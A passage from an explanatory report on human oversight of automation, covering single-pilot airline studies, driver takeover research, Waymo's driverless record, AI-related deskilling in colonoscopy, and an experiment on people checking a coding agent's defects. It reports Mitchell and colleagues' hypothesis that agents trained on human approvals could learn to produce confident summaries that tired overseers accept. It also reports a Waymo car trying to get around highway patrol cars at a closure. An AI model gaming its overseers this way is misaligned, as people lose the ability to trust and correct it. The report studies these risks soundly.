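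Crews in the interrupted group said they took longer to work as a team again. One captain deliberately slowed down to give the first officer time to wake up. Bainbridge's plant operators could get a feel for the process before their shift, but a pilot called back by an alarm would have to get a feel for the flight during the emergency.

One remedy is to bar the woken pilot from acting for a fixed time. Under the A350 crews' rule, the returning captain could not act or join in decisions for 15 minutes after the call. Captains broke this rule on 11 of the 18 flights. They had not really been asleep, so they had no need to wait, but many pilots said that such a rule would not work on a real flight either. Leaving the judgement to the pilot is also risky, because people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

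The captains' ratings of their own situation awareness raise a similar doubt. In the hydraulic scenario, the returning captains' median score was 46.9 on a scale from 4 to 70, compared with 32.8 for the first officers who had been present throughout. Several captains credited the A350's status displays, which may well have helped them catch up. But Endsley's review found that such ratings correlate very poorly with what people actually know.

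After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

### What the conclusion means

Zon and Roelen conclude that a level of safety equivalent to that of normal two-pilot operations "can currently not be demonstrated" for eMCO. They name sleep inertia, cross-checking and the detection of incapacitation as the main problems.

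Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they are developing, such as those for monitoring pilots or briefing them when they return from rest. The researchers could say what these systems would have to achieve, but not whether they would achieve it, so the findings do not show that eMCO is more dangerous.

The simulator experiments could not have demonstrated equivalence either. Even if all 18 flights in the A350 simulator had gone perfectly, the rule of thumb used earlier for accident rates would leave room for a substantial rate of serious errors:

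3 ÷ 18 ≈ 17%

The study also compared the two arrangements one situation at a time, whereas the aim of eMCO is an equivalent level of safety overall. New equipment might make some situations safer, for example by starting an emergency descent automatically when cabin pressure falls. Such gains could in principle offset slower detection of a sick pilot. The study did not estimate how often each situation occurs or how often it ends badly under each arrangement, which would be needed to tell whether they do.

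The conclusion is still sufficient reason for a regulator not to approve eMCO yet, because those who propose a change must show that it is safe enough. It also lists what they must show.

### Manufacturers and pilots

According to EASA's leaflet, the main European manufacturers were confident that they could meet the safety objective, and each was working on its own safety case. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list aims that Airbus presented in 2022, including managing incapacitation and drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit, giving the pilot more support after failures, and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims match the study's main concerns quite well, but they are not evidence that a system works.

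Pilots' associations took the study as support for their opposition. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) describes its concerns as "substantiated" and "supported by science", but accepts that the study is "not a final verdict". The study supports the view that the second pilot does work that nobody has shown how to replace, but not the stronger claim that replacement is impossible. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), from the US pilots' union ALPA, calls for a new way of assessing the risk of incapacitation before eMCO begins.

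Manufacturers could sell aircraft that need fewer pilots on long flights, and pilots' associations represent the people who might lose their jobs. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that the researchers consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as well as IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association. The subject was so sensitive that EASA decided the project should not take part in public conferences. Fischer and colleagues also mention the politics as a possible reason only five crews volunteered in ten months.

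### One pilot for the whole flight

Single-pilot flight is a harder case because there is no second pilot to wake. Close to the ground, even a short delay in noticing that the pilot is incapacitated could be fatal. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck therefore reason that the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself, choose an airport and land there. The pilot would mostly monitor, and would be useful mainly for decisions in situations nobody had foreseen.

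This is almost exactly the job that Bainbridge warned about. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck add that researchers do not yet fully understand how a sudden increase in workload after a long quiet period affects decisions. They conclude that single-pilot airliners cannot be as safe as today's airliners until the industry solves at least the problems of incapacitation, inactivity and cross-checking.

A pilot on the ground could help, but one who watched several flights and stepped in only when something went wrong would face the same boredom and sudden workload. Giving each flight its own full-time ground pilot would avoid this, but would remove the saving that motivates the idea.

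### Rules on crew size and AI

EASA already allows some light business jets, such as the Cessna Citation 525 and the HondaJet, to fly with a single pilot. The approval applies to the cockpit as EASA evaluated it in certification testing, and the HondaJet must have a working autopilot. For large aircraft, the corresponding rule, CS 25.1523, requires the manufacturer to establish a minimum crew that can handle the workload, including navigation, communication, managing the aircraft's systems and command decisions. EASA would have to change its separate two-pilot rule before this test could lead to a single-pilot airliner.

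The United States has a similar rule on minimum crew, and its airline regulations also require at least two pilots. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite accident data from 1980 to 1989 that the FAA published with its guidance on the rule. In 51 cases of incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed the aircraft safely. In charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. The data clearly show the value of a second pilot, but the single-pilot aircraft had neither a colleague asleep on board nor a system that could land them. The data are therefore better evidence about single-pilot flight with 1980s equipment than about eMCO.

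Workload tests for a minimum crew address only some of Bainbridge's problems. They can show whether a well-prepared pilot can manage the workload during the test, but not whether the same pilot will still be able to plan a diversion after an agent has done it for five years, or will notice the agent's first serious mistake after thousands of good suggestions.

EASA is still developing its rules for AI itself. The agency made a regulatory proposal in November 2025 and released its draft concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends EASA's guidance to the most automated level of AI, as well as to reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. The same framework could therefore cover both agents that learn and rule-based agents like the early cockpit assistants. EASA's consultation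 page still lists the paper as "Proposed Issue 3", so it does not appear to be final.

Whether EASA's "human-centric" framework deals with Bainbridge's problems depends on what applicants have to prove. A display can show an explanation that pilots have no time to read, and a procedure can make pilots responsible for overseeing decisions they cannot judge. To show that oversight works, a manufacturer would have to let the agent make mistakes in a simulator and count how many the pilots catch. It would also have to compare how often pilots accept good plans and reject bad ones with and without explanations, to show that the explanations work. At least some of the pilots should have used the agent for months beforehand.

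At the most automated level, there may be no pilot in the cockpit as the safeguard. The manufacturer would then have to show that the software can handle failures itself or that a person on the ground can take over in time.

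## Evidence from driving, medicine and software

Driving allows a comparison that no airline can yet offer, between keeping a human supervisor and removing one. Many ordinary cars steer and brake for a driver who must be ready to take over at any moment, while driverless taxis carry passengers with nobody on board who could take over. Medicine and software provide evidence on two predictions that aviation has tested poorly. The first is that skilled people get worse at a task after a machine starts helping with it, and the second is that they cannot reliably judge a machine's finished work.

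### Drivers who have to supervise

A partly automated car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and step in when the system reaches a limit. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested how well people do this. Drivers on a test track used highly reliable automation to follow another car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, despite reminders to pay attention and instructions about the system's limits.

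A camera would have classed these drivers as attentive. They saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it. Similarly, a cockpit assistant that tracks a pilot's gaze could confirm that the pilot had looked at the fuel figures, but not that the pilot had realised it was time to act.

In other experiments, the car asks the driver to take over. In a 2013 simulator study, *Take over!*, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With five seconds, drivers decided faster but generally responded less well. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton removed the time pressure in 2017, their 26 drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. A warning time that suits the average driver would therefore be too short for some.

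In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found no convincing evidence in crash records that partial automation prevents crashes. It contrasted these systems with automatic emergency braking, which does prevent crashes. Like Auto GCAS in fighter aircraft, emergency braking leaves the person in control and acts only at the last moment.

In the same year, the US road-safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. These cases show how supervision fails but, like aircraft accident reports, they leave out the drivers who stepped in successfully.

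### Cars with nobody to take over

Passengers in a driverless taxi don't supervise the car, so they can't make mistakes in supervising it. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, and that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

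Waymo did the analysis itself, so it chose which human drivers to compare its cars with and how to adjust for unreported crashes. Even if those choices made the human crash rate look twice as high as it really is, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. There is much less evidence about deaths. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

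The same report describes a failure that a human driver would probably have avoided. Several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

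Removing the driver moved the tasks that were not automated to other people. Designers have to foresee unusual road closures, and an oversight can affect the whole fleet. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that by the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix. Police and road authorities may have to mark closures in ways that software can recognise, or tell Waymo about them in advance.

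Waymo also has remote staff who respond to requests for help from its cars, although the car continues to do the driving. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the lights were out, but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Pilots on the ground who each supported several aircraft could face a similar rush if a storm closed a busy airport, and a team sized for an average day would be too small to handle it.

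The contrast between the two kinds of car fits Young and Stanton's rule that designers should either keep people in control or automate the task completely. But Waymo's cars also carry more sensors than most private cars, run in areas the company has mapped, and are maintained by a single fleet operator, and any of these differences could contribute to the contrast.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

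In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who regularly used such software found fewer adenomas without it.

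Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The table shows the results by centre. Its later figures are the published totals minus the earlier counts.

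| Centre | Adenomas found before AI | Adenomas found after AI, without using it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest rates had the largest falls. Chance may explain part of this, since a centre that has had an unusually good few months will tend to do worse in the next few. But chance of this kind would not normally make the rates at all four centres fall together.

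A more serious rival explanation is that the patients and workload changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this extra work might have lowered detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Without those times, nobody can check whether busier doctors looked less carefully.

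The examinations with AI leave the same doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. The doctors may have become worse at searching, with the software making up about half of the loss. Or something unrelated to AI may have lowered detection in every examination, with the software helping a little.

Even if AI was responsible, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors averaged 42 unaided examinations each in the first period and 34 in the second, so they were still getting practice. A change in how they searched the image is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far across the image when AI was marking growths. Doctors used to waiting for a mark might search less actively when working without AI.

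That possibility also weakens the case for a popular remedy. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. The Polish doctors already worked without the software for almost half of their examinations, so if the fall was real, unaided practice alone did not prevent it.

van de Sande and colleagues also object to treating every such fall as harm. Doctors who spend less effort on spotting growths may spend more on inspecting hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve what doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

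In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating. They cite *Flying the Needles*, the comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots, as evidence of a similar effect in aviation. The two studies support each other less than this suggests, because one compared different pilots and the other compared different patients.

### Attempts to find the same effect

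A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians only in the Polish study. Later work has not confirmed that study's finding.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp that looked at least 5 millimetres wide, without waiting for a laboratory to identify it. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

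| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, so these Norwegian doctors probably did not have a decline that large.

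Both results could be right, for either of two reasons. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may last only while doctors continue to use AI on other patients, as the Polish doctors did, and disappear once the software is removed. Alternatively, doctors might miss only the smaller growths. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and in the Polish study the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

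The first explanation would be worrying for pilots, because a crew whose agent failed in flight would suddenly lose help they were used to, as the Polish doctors did, rather than having worked without it for weeks like the Norwegian doctors.

A three-year Japanese study also found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it, at a centre where half the rooms had the software. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve in unaided examinations, and the others stayed about the same. However, doctors may improve through experience over three years, which could hide a small loss caused by AI.

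None of this shows that patients would be better off without the software. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a much larger study in US veterans' hospitals, which received the devices in random order. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites still waiting for it. The study did not establish whether doctors' unaided skill changed. According to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News), a quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed worried about relying on the devices too much. Even if that worry is justified, a hospital that almost always has the AI available could still detect more adenomas with it than without it.

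### Checking an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) examines how people's oversight of an agent changes as they work with it repeatedly. Thirty-six people who could program in Python gave a coding agent six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that the automatic checks caught, and one with a defect that they missed.

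The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants corrected 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but they more often understood what the checks revealed. The next table follows all 71 silent defects through the stages of successful oversight.

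| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Participant made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more defects without a targeted check. The largest group of uncorrected defects came from cases where people checked something, but nothing specific to the task. Some ran the same example again or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, people produced evidence of the defect and misread it.

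Participants rarely realized when they had missed a silent defect, and in 34 of 43 such cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their typing activity was also a poor guide to whether they had succeeded, since those who corrected a defect spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They took longer, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8, though part of that difference must be the time needed to make the correction.

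Skill in Python predicted success, but experience with AI agents did not. Beginners corrected 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, they suggest that a pilot who knows a lot about diversions would supervise an agent better than one who mainly knows about the agent.

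A visible defect seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds for pilots, one good suggestion could undo much of the caution that follows an agent's mistake.

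The improvement between rounds should not reassure an airline much. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six, and participants learned how they had done after only three tasks. A pilot with a good agent might see a serious mistake once in several years, and might never learn about one that caused no harm.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the ability to do it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans and actions than a person can examine, and it asks for approval so often that people stop reading carefully. People also lose the practice that helps them recognise mistakes, as Bainbridge had warned. Developers may then treat these approvals as signs of success when they train the next version, which could learn to produce the confident summaries and simplified plans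 that tired people accept.

The August 2026 paper contains no new experiment. It supports the early steps of its argument with automation research by Bainbridge, Endsley and others, studies of people who rely on AI, and developers' accounts of boredom and fatigue. It also cites early evidence of weaker connections in brain activity when people write essays with a language model, but this does not show that they supervise agents badly. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility, and cite no study that tested people's ability to oversee an agent before and after months of doing so.

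Their slogan also combines two possible causes of skill loss, overseeing an agent and no longer doing the work. People who oversee an agent have usually given it the work, and that may be why they lose skill. Someone who neither wrote code nor checked an agent's code would probably lose at least as much. A researcher could separate the causes by comparing people who do the work, people who check an agent's work, and people who do neither. If the checkers kept more skill than the third group, overseeing would be a poor substitute for practice but not itself harmful. In the coding experiment, at least, people became better at oversight over a single session with feedback.

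The paper recommends that developers and employers give the needs of overseers as much weight as the agent's capabilities. This recommendation does not depend on the slogan. The first round of the coding experiment supports it, since participants missed most silent defects before long use could have eroded their abilities.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own decision before they see the agent's, regularly work without AI, take enforced breaks, and have no productivity targets that discourage careful checking. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, although Bainbridge had rejected artificial failures. A planted bug in software is fairly safe if someone removes it before release, but a planted error in a diversion plan could mislead a crew during a real emergency, so an airline should keep such tests in the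 simulator.

They consider the objection that better agents will make oversight obsolete. They reply that perfect agents are unrealistic, and that training on human ratings passes on the raters' weaknesses. But the objection holds if an agent is safer alone than with a person overseeing it, even if the agent is imperfect. Waymo's figures suggest that this is possible for at least one difficult task.

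### How far the findings carry over to flying

How much of this evidence applies to a cockpit depends on how long people have to respond, whether they find out about mistakes, how well trained they are, and what happens if they stop.

| Work | Time to respond | Feedback on mistakes | Training | Stopping safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly automated car | Usually seconds | Immediate after a crash or near miss, otherwise often none | Ordinary driving licence | Often possible, but risky on a fast road |
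| Driverless car | None needed from the passenger; remote staff may have longer | The company can review recorded drives | Remote staff trained by the company | Usually possible, but may block traffic |
| Colonoscopy with AI | Seconds to notice a growth, minutes to look again | A missed growth may not come to light for years | Medical specialists | The doctor can usually stop and repeat the examination |
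| Coding agent | Minutes to days before release | Fast for visible failures, slow for silent ones | From none to professional | Usually possible before release |
| Airliner | Seconds for loss of control, often much longer for a diversion | Fast for errors in the flight path, often none for a poor plan | Training for the aircraft type and regular simulator checks | Impossible until the aircraft has landed |

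Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, and in cruise they often have more time to respond, so the share of drivers who hit the obstacle is a poor guide to how many pilots would fail to act. Those drivers saw a problem and expected the car to deal with it, and pilots who fail to act may well do so for the same reason.

Waymo's record is the best evidence here that removing the supervisor can work, but it depends partly on the car being able to stop and wait for advice when it does not understand a junction. An aircraft can circle while someone works out what to do, but only while the fuel lasts and nothing on board is getting worse. An agent flying alone would always need a plan good enough to carry out, even when it was unsure of the situation.

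Doctors resemble pilots more closely in training, but they use the AI many times a week for a central part of their work. A pilot might go months without needing an agent's diversion plan, so any effect on pilots could take much longer to appear. The yearly simulator tests suggested earlier for airlines would avoid the Polish study's problem of changing patients, since every pilot could face equally difficult emergencies.

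The coding experiment is the closest parallel to an agent's effect on planning, because people had to judge finished work that looked right. A crew with a fire on board would not have 11 minutes to examine a plan. But airlines could copy the feedback that participants received between rounds. After a flight where the agent proposed a diversion, an instructor could show the crew what the proposal left out and which check would have revealed the omission.
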